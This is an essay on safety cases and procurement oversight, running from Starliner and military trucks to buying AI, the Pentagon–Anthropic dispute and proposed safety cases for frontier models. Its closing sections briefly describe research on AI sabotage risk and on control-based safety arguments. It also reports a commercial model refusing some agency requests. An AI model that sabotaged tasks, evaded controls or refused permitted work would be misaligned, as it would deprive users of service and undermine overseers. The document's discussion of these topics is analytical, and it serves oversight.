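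Jared Isaacman, NASA's administrator, placed part of the blame on NASA. "While Boeing built Starliner, NASA accepted it," he said in a statement reproduced in NASA Watch's *Boeing Starliner* (2026). In a letter to staff, quoted in *NASA chief classifies Starliner flight as "Type A" mishap*, he acknowledged design and engineering deficiencies but called decision-making and leadership the most troubling failure. Particle News, a news aggregator, reports that he also cited weak oversight and advocacy for the programme.

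That advocacy was understandable, because NASA wanted two companies that could reach the station so that a problem with one would not ground its astronauts. But this also gave managers a reason to approve Starliner's launch. In August 2024, having SpaceX as an alternative made it easier for NASA to overrule Boeing and bring Starliner back without its crew.

NASA also had an outside adviser, the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which NASASpaceflight (2026) describes as deeply involved in oversight of all the agency's crewed vehicles. But NASA's managers, not the panel, decide whether to fly.

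Boeing said it had made substantial progress on the technical problems and significant changes to its culture since the flight. In November 2025, NASA had already cut its firm order from six operational missions to four and decided that the first would carry only cargo.

### Crew Dragon under the same programme

Buying a service is not enough to explain Starliner's problems. NASA bought SpaceX's Crew Dragon under the same programme, also at a fixed price and with the design left to the company, and Crew Dragon did not have similar problems.

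| | Starliner | Crew Dragon |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum contract value in 2014 | $4.2 billion | $2.6 billion |
| First uncrewed orbital test | December 2019, did not reach the station | March 2019, docked with the station |
| Major setback on the ground | Stuck propulsion valves, 2021 | Capsule exploded during an engine test, 2019 |
| First crewed flight | June 2024, returned without its crew | May 2020, returned with its crew |

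Crew Dragon has carried crews to the station regularly since November 2020. The explosion shows that its development involved some danger, but the capsule was empty and on the ground, and SpaceX changed the design before anyone flew.

The comparison shows that the contract can't be the whole explanation, but it covers only two companies, which differed in other ways. SpaceX had been flying a cargo version of Dragon to the station since 2012, which gave it years of flight data on a related design. It also made its own thrusters, so its designers did not depend on a subcontractor to understand them.

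NASA also watched Boeing less closely than SpaceX. A software error had spoiled Starliner's first test in 2019. The following year, programme manager Steve Stich said that NASA might not have had enough people embedded in Boeing's software work. It had spent more time on SpaceX because that company's approach was newer. The contract had allowed NASA to scrutinise Boeing more closely, but NASA had partly relied on the reputation of a company it had worked with for decades.

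A buyer using this kind of contract can decide where to send its engineers based on the evidence for each part, no matter how familiar the supplier is. NASA could have required a ground test of Starliner's thrusters with realistic heating before the crewed flight, agreed at the start who would pay for it, and made the subcontractor share the raw results.

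## Accepting the risk and handling later design changes

NASA could refuse to bring its astronauts home on Starliner because it had its own test data and another spacecraft. An official deciding whether to accept a new army truck rarely has either, and must rely mainly on the contractor's safety case report. Once the official signs, soldiers can use the truck. In the United States, government approval of a design can also prevent an injured soldier from suing the contractor. The truck may then stay in service for decades, while the army modifies it and the contractor's engineers retire.

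### What to read and what to ask

Under the procedure for British project teams, the safety committee and any independent auditor review the report before the official authorises it, and the official should make sure that someone has resolved the problems they raised. The MOD template calls for an executive summary confirming that the work is going satisfactorily, so a busy official will learn most from the assumptions, the requirements the system may not meet, the unfinished safety work, the limits on use and the counter-evidence (any evidence that might refute the case). The auditor's own report should be included too.

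The MOD recommends listing the assumptions in a separate document, so that people who know the subject can correct them well before the report arrives. An army transport officer who saw "300 hours a year" at that stage could have objected before anyone used the figure to calculate an accident rate.

| Question for the contractor and the project team | Answer that would justify refusing to sign |
|---|---|
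| Does the report cover this version of the truck and the way the army will use it? | The evidence comes from a lighter version, or only from driving in daylight |
| Which hazards are still open? | Crews would face one of them before anyone had finished assessing it |
| What evidence counts against the case? | The contractor offers none and cannot explain how it looked |
| Which specialists disagree? | The team rejected their advice without giving written reasons |
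| Which limits on use does safety depend on? | Crews could not keep to them in ordinary service |

The procedure covers all these subjects but does not list grounds for refusal. The grounds in the table are suggestions, based largely on what went wrong with Nimrod and Ajax.

### Signing with conditions

Officials often have to decide before they have all the evidence. The MOD lets them proceed with "caveats", temporary limits on use, but warns them not to rush caveats to meet a milestone. They must consider how users will learn of each limit, who will enforce it, whether it creates a new danger, and whether several limits might interact.

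Suppose the truck's night trial is late and its brakes overheat at speed. The official bans night driving and limits speed to 30 kilometres an hour. Each condition is sensible, but a 270-kilometre supply run now takes nine hours, and in midwinter there may be only eight hours of daylight. Crews will have to break one of the limits or stop overnight somewhere that may be dangerous. A transport officer would spot this quickly, but an engineer considering each hazard separately might not.

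A caveat also needs a plan for removing it, with a review and the normal approvals. Otherwise crews may get used to ignoring it, or a commander may lift it because nobody remembers why it was there.

### Recording disagreement

The MOD's procedure requires a record of specialist advice, of the kind the 2021 Ajax review recommended. An official who rejects independent advice has to give reasons and evidence. If specialists keep raising the same concern and the team keeps discounting it, a more senior safety official has to endorse the decision. The official must also consider the combined effect of all the advice.

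DE&S (2024) adds that the senior responsible owner must be told about any appropriate specialist advice that the team does not follow. This would make it harder to repeat the reassurance that preceded the Ajax readiness declaration, if the record includes the specialist's own words and not just the team's summary.

Only some reviewers have the power to stop a system, which the MOD calls a "red card". The rest can only object. When a system is about to enter service, the authority that releases it to users has a red card, and so does any nuclear regulator involved. The panel that reviews munitions and explosives does not. The authority for a ship can keep a new weapon off that ship but cannot stop the weapon entering service elsewhere. An official should check whether each reviewer who signed had a red card, because a reviewer without one may have endorsed a system it would have preferred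 to delay.

Refusing a contractor also takes technical confidence. DE&S requires its most senior safety signatories to be chartered engineers of at least two-star rank, equivalent to a major general. Its chief executive and director of engineering can agree to waive either requirement. When these signatories change jobs, their successors must review the risks that others have escalated.

Acceptance can also end. The MOD tells teams to keep trying to refute the safety case throughout a system's life. If new evidence undermines an argument they accepted, they have to reassess the system and may have to withdraw it from service. For land equipment, both signatories of Part 3, which covers operation, have to sign again whenever that part changes, and either could refuse.

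### What the signature does in law

In Britain, the contractor keeps its statutory duties and can still be prosecuted after an official has approved its design. The Ministry of Defence states that complying with its safety standard does not in itself relieve anyone of a legal obligation. Legal exemptions for the armed forces generally do not cover activities that a contractor controls.

American law can protect the contractor from liability. On 27 April 1983 a Marine Corps helicopter crashed into the sea off Virginia during a training exercise. David Boyle, the copilot, survived the impact but could not get out, and drowned. His father sued the manufacturer, Sikorsky, arguing that the escape hatch opened outwards, which made it useless under water, and that other equipment obstructed the handle. A jury awarded him $725,000, but an appeals court overturned the award.

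In the Supreme Court's *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp* (1988), five of the nine justices held that a contractor is not liable under state law for a design defect in military equipment if three conditions are met:

1. The United States approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the United States about any dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

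The majority reasoned that choosing a military design involves weighing safety against combat effectiveness, and that federal law already protects the government from being sued over such choices. If families could sue the contractor over the same choice, contractors would raise their prices and the government would pay. The first two conditions are meant to ensure that an official considered the design feature. Without the third, a contractor would have a reason to hide dangers, because it might lose the contract by disclosing them and would face no penalty for staying silent. The justices sent the case back for the appeals court to clarify whether a reasonable jury could have found for Boyle's father under this test.

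The contractor can use the defence even if it wrote the entire design. The Supreme Court rejected a stricter test that would have required a company with more than a minimal part in the design to warn of its risks, point out the alternatives it knew of and receive clear authority to proceed. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, has likewise said that the government can approve specifications it did not prepare. After an F-16 fighter crashed and killed its pilot, Captain Theodore Harduvel, a jury awarded $3.1 million against General Dynamics, but an appeals court reversed the award because of *Boyle*, in an opinion by Justice Powell.

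American service members generally cannot sue the government for injuries suffered in the course of military service. If an official's signature also frees the designer from liability, an injured service member may have nobody to sue over the design, even if both the company and the official were careless.

Justice William Brennan similarly complained in his dissent that the required approval might be "no more than a rubber stamp" from an official who lacked the expertise to notice the defect. The third condition does not solve this problem, because it covers only the dangers that the contractor knew about. It gives a contractor good reason to report a fault it finds, but a contractor that never looked for faults can keep its protection.

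The defence generally does not protect the manufacturer from liability if an official orders a stock helicopter by its model number, because the government has not made a considered choice about the hatch. In *Snell v. Bell Helicopter Textron Inc*, an appeals court found that a reasonable jury could reject the defence because the evidence might not satisfy the first condition.

The Supreme Court also read *Boyle* narrowly in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026). In 2016, a Taliban operative working for a subcontractor of Fluor set off a bomb at an American base in Afghanistan where Fluor provided services. Winston Hencely, a soldier who was badly injured when he confronted the bomber, sued Fluor for negligent supervision. The justices held by six to three that federal law did not bar his claim, because the military had neither ordered nor authorised the conduct he complained of. They said that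 *Boyle* protects a contractor only when the government directed it to do the very thing at issue, and generally gives no protection where the specifications do not address the defect. Since Fluor was providing a service, the ruling left the three conditions for equipment in place.

An American official can keep more responsibility with the designer by specifying a result, such as how quickly a crew must be able to escape from a submerged helicopter, and leaving the design of the hatch to the company. The company may regain its protection if the official later approves detailed drawings of the hatch. Before approving them, the official should ask the company for a written list of every danger it knows of and record which features government engineers examined. The list would help a court apply the third condition and give the official another chance to reject the hatch.

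### Keeping the case up to date

The official approves a particular design for a particular use, and both will change. Under Defence Standard 00-056, the contractor has to record the build state of every item it delivers, meaning the parts and modifications that item actually has. If the army fits two tonnes of armour to 60 of its 200 trucks, a commander has to know which 60 can no longer carry a full load.

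Suppose a fully loaded truck weighs 22 tonnes and stops in 40 metres, against a requirement of 42. If the brakes supply the same force to a 24-tonne truck, the stopping distance rises in proportion to the weight:

40 × 24/22 = 43.6 metres

The armoured truck fails the requirement although its brakes are unchanged. An engineer who analysed only the armour's brackets and bolts would miss this, so the contractor has to update the hazard analysis for the whole system. If a change makes the truck less safe, the contractor has to propose further changes to restore its safety. Where the contract includes support, the contractor must also make sure the safety committee approves each change before anyone carries it out.

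A contractor that installs a change must plan the switch to the new configuration and, where reasonably practicable, a way back to the old one. It must also remove temporary fixes once a permanent fix is in place. The ministry can decline a safety change because it needs the equipment for operations, but the accountable official then remains responsible for the risk.

The safety case, its report and the command summary should all be updated together. The Ministry of Defence accepts that updates cost money and that someone has to judge whether a change is important enough to need one. Judging each change separately is reasonable for a new door handle, but small changes add up. Twenty modifications of 100 kilograms each add as much weight as the armour, yet nobody may think any one of them worth a new analysis. The team could avoid this by setting a total weight at which it must review the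 case. Frequent software releases, including updates to AI models, create the same problem much faster.

A change in how equipment is used can matter as much to its safety case as a new part. The reasons the MOD lists for revising a safety case include new roles, new operating environments, service beyond the design life and contracting out safety management. The contractor only has to monitor changes it can see, so it and the army need to agree how the army will report changes made in the field, such as armour that a unit welds on.

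### A missile battery that ran for 100 hours

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. A nearby Patriot air-defence battery had failed to track it. The US General Accounting Office investigated for Congress and reported in *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) that the army had been using the battery in a way its designers had not expected.

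Patriot's designers had expected it to defend Europe mainly against aircraft and to move often, running for only a few hours in each place. In Saudi Arabia it stayed in one place and defended against much faster ballistic missiles. The software made a tiny error in converting the computer's clock count into seconds, and the error grew the longer the computer ran. After eight hours, the radar was searching for a Scud about 55 metres from where it should have been. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours, so its radar was off by nearly 700 metres.

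Two weeks before the attack, Israeli users had given the army data showing the loss of accuracy. Army officials had the software corrected, but assumed that no other users ran their batteries for so long. On 21 February they warned users about "very long" run times without saying how long that was. Restarting the computer would have reset the clock and took about a minute. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

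Patriot had no British-style safety case, but its software was adequate only under an assumption about running time, which the new use broke. An instruction in the command summary to "restart every eight hours" would have given the crew a specific action to take. It might not have saved the barracks, because critics dispute how many Scuds Patriot hit even when it was working properly.

### When only the contractor has the data

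Correcting Patriot's software required people who understood the code. A buyer that lacks both the design data and the right to use them has to ask the original contractor to analyse every change and pay whatever it charges. The contractor may also refuse, go out of business or lose the engineers who did the work.

Defence Standard 00-056 partly addresses this problem by making the contractor keep the records behind its analysis for as long as the contract and the law require. The contractor must also keep the files readable as software changes, and discuss the options with the ministry if that becomes very expensive. But these duties fall on the contractor, so they give little protection if the company collapses. The ministry may also have the right to see the data but not to give them to a competitor.

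| What goes wrong | What the buyer can arrange in advance | What may still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| The contractor refuses or overcharges | Delivery of the full safety case and design data, with a licence for other firms to use them | Data that belong to subcontractors |
| The contractor goes out of business | Escrow, in which a third party holds a copy and releases it if the company fails | Changes made since the last deposit, and people who understand the files |
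| The contractor's experts leave | A paid support agreement, written reasons for design decisions, and time for successors to work alongside them | Knowledge that nobody wrote down |

Escrow is often cheaper than immediate delivery, and a contractor may accept it more readily because its trade secrets stay private unless it fails. But a copy deposited when the contract was signed will be out of date once the truck's design changes. The contract should require a new deposit after every significant change, and should cover the software and test data needed to use the files. The buyer can test the deposit by asking an outside engineer to repeat one important calculation, such as the stopping distance, without the contractor's help. If the engineer can't do it, the buyer can ask for what is missing while the contractor is still in business.

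Experts are harder to replace. The standard requires the contractor to keep evidence that its safety staff are competent and to update that evidence when they leave, but this only shows the buyer what expertise has been lost. For its most important equipment, a ministry can pay the original supplier to maintain its knowledge, as nuclear operators do, but no support agreement will survive the supplier's collapse. If the supplier does collapse, the ministry needs its own engineers or another company that has already worked on the design.

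Contractors can fairly object to handing over all their design data, which may be their most valuable asset. A buyer that demands all of it will pay more and may attract fewer bidders. A ministry that buys a common commercial truck can probably find another supplier and needs only its limits and maintenance data. But if the ministry plans to keep a specialised vehicle for 30 years and modify it repeatedly, it should pay for the analyses behind the brakes, the structure and the software while companies are still competing for the contract.

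If the data are no longer available, the buyer can try to reconstruct part of the argument. For old equipment that never had a safety case, the MOD uses a safety appraisal, in which a team identifies the likely hazards from the equipment's roles, its accident and defect records, and its users' experience. An appraisal can show that the brakes have worked well so far, but not how close they are to their limit, so it offers little help to an official deciding whether the truck can carry another two tonnes.

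## What public buyers require of AI developers

A buyer can inspect much less of an AI model than of an army truck. An outside engineer can weigh the truck, take its brakes apart and measure its stopping distance. An AI model consists largely of billions of numbers, called weights, which the developer sets by training the model on data it may not share. Nobody can read a safety argument from those numbers, so the buyer depends on what the developer discloses, what the buyer's own staff can test and what the contract lets the buyer keep.

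### UK defence: named officers and levels of risk

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, covers uses of AI from target recognition to personnel software, but excludes low-risk uses of ordinary office tools. The ministry described it as an "aiming point" because many of the supporting tools did not yet exist. Project teams that cannot comply must assess and manage the extra risk.

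Each main branch of the ministry must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who makes sure proper checks are in place for all the branch's AI projects. When a project moves from development into use, the receiving branch's officer must understand and accept the risk. Every year, the branch's board sends the ministry's second most senior civil servant a statement of assurance backed by auditable evidence.

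These officers do not replace the accountable person. The usual safety rules still apply, and a project team must include the AI's risks in the safety case for the wider system. But the directive spreads responsibility more widely than a truck's safety case normally does. Others share responsibility with the operator and the duty holder for how the AI behaves, and somebody must answer for matters such as whether the training data were correct.

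Each use of AI gets one of five ratings for "ethical risk", which includes the risk of physical injury. The branch can approve minor and moderate risks itself. Major risks go to a ministry-wide body, such as the committee that approves investments. Severe and critical risks go to the second most senior civil servant or, in exceptional cases, to ministers.

The rating reflects the risk that remains if every control works as intended, so it has a weakness similar to that of the American risk matrix. Suppose the army buys a model that flags dangerous brake faults in workshop reports. If a mechanic also reads each report, a fault the model misses does little harm, so the team might rate the risk as minor. But if the mechanics come to trust the model and stop reading the reports, a missed fault could kill a driver. A team that is too optimistic about the mechanics would therefore understate the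 danger and keep the decision away from senior officials.

### The conditions in which the model works

The ministry requires each team to define the AI's operational design domain, the conditions for which it was designed. The approved domain covers only the conditions in which someone has shown that the AI performs acceptably. For the brake model, the approved domain might be typed English reports on three types of truck. The team must test the model throughout the domain and at its edges, and show that it behaves safely when it receives input from outside the domain, such as a photograph of a handwritten note. Once the model is in service, the team must monitor its performance and check whether it is still working inside the domain.

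The domain serves the same purpose as the truck's weight limit, but is harder to enforce. A soldier can weigh a truck, while it is hard to measure when a new generation of mechanics has begun to describe faults in different words. If a product was designed for civilians, the team must identify how military use differs, including the possibility that an enemy will try to deceive the product.

The directive relies on two existing standards. Defence Standard 00-056 applies because AI always operates inside a larger system, whose safety the contractor has to analyse. A companion software standard, 00-055, covers machine learning, in which a program learns from data, but did not cover other kinds of AI when the ministry issued the directive.

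Engineers normally trace each software requirement to the code that meets it and the test that checks it, and the safety argument relies on that trace. The UK Ministry of Defence acknowledges that with a machine learning model, the trace is often lost at the level of detailed design. An engineer may also be unable to explain why the model gave a particular answer. The ministry therefore relies mainly on testing, and forbids AI where the remaining uncertainty is too great.

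### The same confidence in bought AI

The ministry requires as much confidence in AI that it buys as in AI built in-house. A supplier must show that it has the people, processes and experience to make the product, and supply evidence suited to how much the user will rely on it. If the supplier builds on someone else's software, it must argue convincingly that this does not undermine confidence in the result. Where the evidence falls short, the project team may have to set up extra checks.

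This is a sensible principle, since a driver whose brakes fail is in the same danger whether or not the ministry bought the faulty model off the shelf. But it is difficult to apply to a large language model. The directive requires the team to document the source of all the data used for training and testing. A company that trained a small model on the army's own workshop reports could do this, but one that built its product on a general-purpose model probably could not, because developers of such models seldom disclose all their training data.

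The directive's wording on access is weaker. Contracts "should consider" access to data, algorithms and models throughout the product's life, and "should" here means recommended practice. An official can therefore be required to establish where the data came from without having secured any right to see them.

### The Model Arena and the cost of testing

The ministry's AI Model Arena, a recently launched pilot, lets officials test suppliers' claims. It runs models in realistic military settings, with varied inputs and attempts to mislead them, rather than on fixed public benchmarks that a developer may have trained for. The ministry's Defence AI Centre also provides a standard form for describing an AI system, called a model card, and a process for rating the system's risk.

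CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank, welcomes these tools but finds gaps in them. The arena is not permanently established and has no published plan that suppliers can prepare for. There is no defined process for using its results to monitor a system in service. Each model card describes its system in its own terms, so officials lack a common vocabulary for comparing products.

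Testing a model properly takes a lot of work. Suppose officials want 95% confidence that the brake model misses fewer than one dangerous fault in 1,000. If it catches every fault in the test, the number of test reports *n* has to satisfy:

0.999^*n* ≤ 0.05

By this calculation, the model must handle about 3,000 reports of dangerous faults without a miss. If a mechanic needs ten minutes to establish the right answer for each report, the set takes 500 hours. Passing supports confidence in one version for one use, and only if the test reports resemble those the army will write later. When the developer releases a new version, the ministry's rules require tests of old and new behaviour, because retraining can damage abilities the model already had. The mechanics' answers can be reused, but a developer that has seen the reports could train on them, so officials would need to keep the reports secret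 or write new ones. Six new sets a year would take 3,000 hours of mechanics' time, more than one full-time mechanic could work.

CSIS proposes a quicker route for routine updates, such as retraining on recent data for the same use, while keeping full testing for material changes. But someone has to judge which updates are routine. If that person works for the developer, the buyer is in the same position as the FAA, which relied on Boeing to point out significant changes to the 737 MAX.

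### Too few people who can question a supplier

Buying is also getting faster. Since April 2026 the ministry has sent software, AI and off-the-shelf products through a three-month route, whereas contracts worth more than £20 million previously took an average of 6.5 years to award. A parliamentary inquiry in 2025 found that AI expertise had limited influence on decisions about what to buy. The ministry has begun a course on buying AI for its commercial staff, but CSIS doubts that current efforts can keep up with the volume of purchases ahead. It recommends specialist training for those who manage riskier projects and basic training for all procurement officers, since a product bought for some other purpose may contain AI.

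The problem extends beyond Britain. Goussac and Boulanin (2026) used policy documents, interviews and a closed workshop to examine how armed forces are speeding up their purchases in *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). They conclude that buyers need enough technical knowledge to ask whether they need AI, and must be able to test suppliers' claims independently. They found it hard to establish how states that have promised to use military AI responsibly apply those promises when they buy it.

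They recommend that governments publish what they expect from suppliers, including acceptable error rates, test methods and documents. A published error rate would give the developer a known target to design and test for, and give officials a clear reason to reject a product that missed it.

Some suppliers sell AI as a service and update it continuously over the internet. Goussac and Boulanin point out that military buying assumes a finished product, which officials can test and certify once. With these services, a soldier may be using a different version from the one that passed the test.

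### Who keeps the weights

A buyer that holds a model's weights can keep using the version it tested. However, the ministry's standard contract terms on intellectual property developed around patents, designs and technical documents. According to CSIS, they do not cover training data, weights, evaluation data, or the settings that make a model work in a particular product.

The think tank recommends new standard clauses for each of these. It also wants the ministry to secure tools for moving to another supplier, disclosure of any other company's model inside the product, and minimum notice before a developer withdraws or materially changes a service. The weights and training data would go into escrow in case the developer went out of business or refused access.

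Model weights held in escrow would protect the ministry differently from a deposit of truck drawings. With the weights, the right software and enough computing power, the ministry could run the old model the next day without understanding how the developer made it. Correcting a fault would be much harder, since that might require the training data, the training methods and people who know how to use them. Developers also have good reason to refuse escrow. Anyone who stole the weights would have a working copy of the product, and a company that sells one model to thousands of customers has little need to hand it over to win a single contract. A small specialist firm might agree, but could lose its main asset if the terms were too broad.

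### Civilian rules in the United States and the European Union

The main rules on how American federal agencies buy AI come from the White House's Office of Management and Budget. Its memorandum M-25-22, issued in April 2025, directed agencies to write contracts that let them monitor a system's performance and move their data and models to another supplier. Developers may not use an agency's non-public data to train commercially available models without the agency's explicit consent. Contracts should also require suppliers to give notice before adding new AI features. For "high-impact" uses, such as decisions about a person's benefits, a companion memorandum required agencies to test the system before use, assess its effects and arrange human oversight.

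Memorandum M-26-04, issued in December 2025, added requirements for language models to be truthful and ideologically neutral. It followed an executive order that directed officials to avoid demanding model weights where practicable and to accept other documents as evidence. American policy thus gives agencies some protection against depending on one supplier, but does not encourage them to obtain the model itself. M-25-22 also excludes national security systems.

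The EU's AI Act places duties on the developer whether or not a buyer asks for them. The company that puts a high-risk system on the market, called the provider, must manage its risks, document it, design it for human oversight and show that it meets the Act's requirements before sale. The organisation that uses it, called the deployer, must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee it and report serious incidents. Public bodies must also assess how most such systems would affect people's rights before using them. These duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply, but developers of general-purpose models must already give documentation to companies that build on those models.

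Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a buyer can take on a provider's duties without intending to. If a welfare office buys a general-purpose assistant for writing letters and then uses it to decide who qualifies for benefits, it becomes the provider because it has turned the product into a high-risk system. The same happens if a buyer substantially modifies a system that was already high-risk. The original developer must then help with information and technical access, unless it clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one. If the developer's terms include that exclusion, the welfare office can be left responsible for a safety argument that it lacks the information to make.

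| | UK defence | US federal agencies | EU high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| What binds the developer | The contract | Mainly the contract | The Act |
| Who answers for use | Named officials | The agency | The deployer |
| What happens after a change | The team tests old and new behaviour | The supplier gives notice of new AI features | Anyone who substantially modifies the system becomes its provider |
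| Military use | Covered | National security systems excluded | Excluded if the use is exclusively military, defence or national security |

An army in the EU can still benefit indirectly from the Act if it buys a product that the developer also sells to civilians, because the developer will have prepared documents for those customers. For a purely military product, the army has to ask for the documents in the contract.

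### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A contract dispute in the United States has raised the question of who may limit or alter a model after a government buys it. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's language model, Claude, since 2024. In July 2025 Anthropic won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or the mass surveillance of Americans.

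That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. The company dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. Such a clause settles who decides how to use a model, but provides no evidence that the model is reliable enough for a particular use.

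After Anthropic refused a final deadline on 27 February, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products. Hegseth said he would designate the company a risk to the military's supply chain, and he barred every military contractor from doing business with it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* described the disagreement as one over who decides which functions an AI tool can safely perform.

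The Pentagon's case was partly technical. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, wrote in a memo that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also objected that Anthropic wanted an "approval role" in operations. He later explained that its leaders had told officials to call the company in real time if they needed an exception to one of its limits. A commander whose plan depends on a tool cannot reasonably wait for the supplier to respond. Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank that supports the Pentagon's position, argued more broadly in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty about whether an essential system will be available.

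Anthropic replied that it had based its limits on its knowledge of how its models behave and fail. It did not think Claude could carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and feared that Claude, if used for surveillance, might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. It also argued that existing law did not account for what AI makes possible in surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and offered to help the department move to another supplier.

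The limit on autonomous weapons resembles a truck maker's weight limit because it rests partly on a claim about what the product can do, so a buyer can ask for the test results and run its own trials. The limit on surveillance depends much more on what the law ought to allow, and a developer's knowledge of its model gives it no special authority on that. Anthropic also said that dropping the limits would contradict its founding purpose, so its position was not purely an engineering judgement. The comparison with a weight limit is only partial, because British practice requires a supplier to state such limits but lets the accountable official decide whether to exceed them, whereas Anthropic's terms would have made exceeding them a breach of contract.

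### What Anthropic could change after delivery

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (27 August 2026) states that nobody disputed that Anthropic had no access to models running on the Pentagon's systems. It could not alter them, shut them down or see what users typed. To change Claude, Anthropic had to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers tested before approving it for operations. Anthropic had no technical means to enforce the two prohibitions, which were only contract terms.

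Michael had also warned that Claude might "drift" as Anthropic introduced new data. The court found that a deployed model does not change or degrade on its own, but CSIS treats drift as one of the main dangers of military AI. Both can be right, because a model's weights can stay the same while the reports, targets or enemy tactics it deals with change. The buyer can see that change more easily than the developer, particularly when the developer cannot observe the model in use.

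These findings apply to the version supplied for national security work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used Anthropic's commercial model, which refused some of its requests. Anthropic worked with the agency and its suppliers to resolve the problem. The commercial model has safeguards that can intervene during use, so an agency that buys an ordinary online service should not assume that it has the same protection against outside control as the Pentagon.

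### Two courts and two statutes

Hegseth had used two laws to designate Anthropic, and the company had to challenge them in different courts.

| | California district court, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit appeals court, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, on defence systems | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, on federal purchasing |
| Whose conduct creates the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
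| Importance of Anthropic's lack of access | It undermined the Pentagon's case | Training before delivery was enough |
| Retaliation for the company's public statements | Proved | Rejected |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

The California judge, Rita Lin, accepted that the Pentagon could choose any supplier, but held that it had punished Anthropic for criticising the government. She noted that Hegseth had threatened to use emergency powers to compel the company to supply Claude days before the designation. Michael was still negotiating the day after the designation, and wrote that the two sides were "very close". She thought neither the threat nor the continued talks were consistent with a real fear of sabotage.

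The statute before the appeals court in Washington covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product in ways that affect how it works. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), the majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was itself manipulation, which made the risk a "certainty". The court therefore did not need to find that Anthropic might sabotage anything. The judges accepted that the company had noble intentions, but the Associated Press's *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes them as holding that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". They had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the other statute.

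Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its contracts, but contractors have to remove it only when a contracting officer tells them to in writing. Judge Lin's injunction still blocks the broader ban.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels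 Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the court would probably agree to a rehearing because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The government's view of the case's significance is hard to accept, because most developers train their models to refuse some requests and the majority's reading could apply to almost any of them. The law does not oblige the Pentagon to exclude these developers, but any that want its business now have a reason to keep quiet about their models' limits or to describe them as vaguely as possible. That would leave an accountable official with less of the information a safety case needs.

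A contract can reduce this problem by having the developer describe the model's limits and the official decide how to use it. The developer would list the uses it has tested, the uses for which it thinks the model is unreliable, and the requests the model will refuse. It would also promise not to change the delivered version without notice and a new test. The official could then decide whether to go beyond the tested uses, and record the reasons. A developer that wants to rule out a particular use entirely would have to settle that before signing, while the buyer can still choose another supplier.

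## Checking an AI developer's safety claims from outside

A developer's list of tested uses and known limits helps an official only if it is accurate, and few buyers can check it. The developer has the training records, the unreleased versions of the model and the results of tests it chose not to publish. Since 2025 a few outsiders have seen some of this material. For a general-purpose model, their reviews are the closest equivalent to an independent assessor's report.

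### What a safety case for a model would argue

A safety case covers a given use, but a general-purpose model has many. The same model may write letters for a welfare office, sort brake reports for an army and write software inside the company that made it. No developer can analyse every use, so most proposals for model safety cases have concentrated on catastrophes that a model might cause, or help someone cause, in almost any setting.

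*Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (Clymer et al., 2024) describes four arguments a developer could make in a safety case: that the model is incapable of causing a catastrophe, that outside controls would prevent one, that the model is trustworthy although it could cause one, and that credible AI advisers judge it safe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl et al., 2024) explains how companies and governments might use safety cases and what research is still needed.

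The argument from incapability, that a model is too weak to cause serious harm, is the simplest of the four, but each more capable model weakens it until it no longer holds. The developer then needs evidence about controls or trustworthiness, which is harder to get.

In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), Habli and colleagues at the University of York argue that a safety case for the model alone is too narrow. They would assess the whole system in its technical and social setting, whether the AI is a narrow tool or a general-purpose model. This matters to a buyer because even if a developer proved that its model cannot help anyone build a biological weapon, the army would still not know how many brake faults the model misses.

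### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's risk reports are the documents that most resemble a safety case for a general-purpose model. The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), was practice for obligations the company might later face under its own safety policy. It calls the risk of Anthropic's models autonomously contributing to a catastrophe "very low, but not fully negligible". Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the policy now calls for a report every three to six months. He adds that the company can change the policy at any time and that it promises only to work towards comprehensive outside review.

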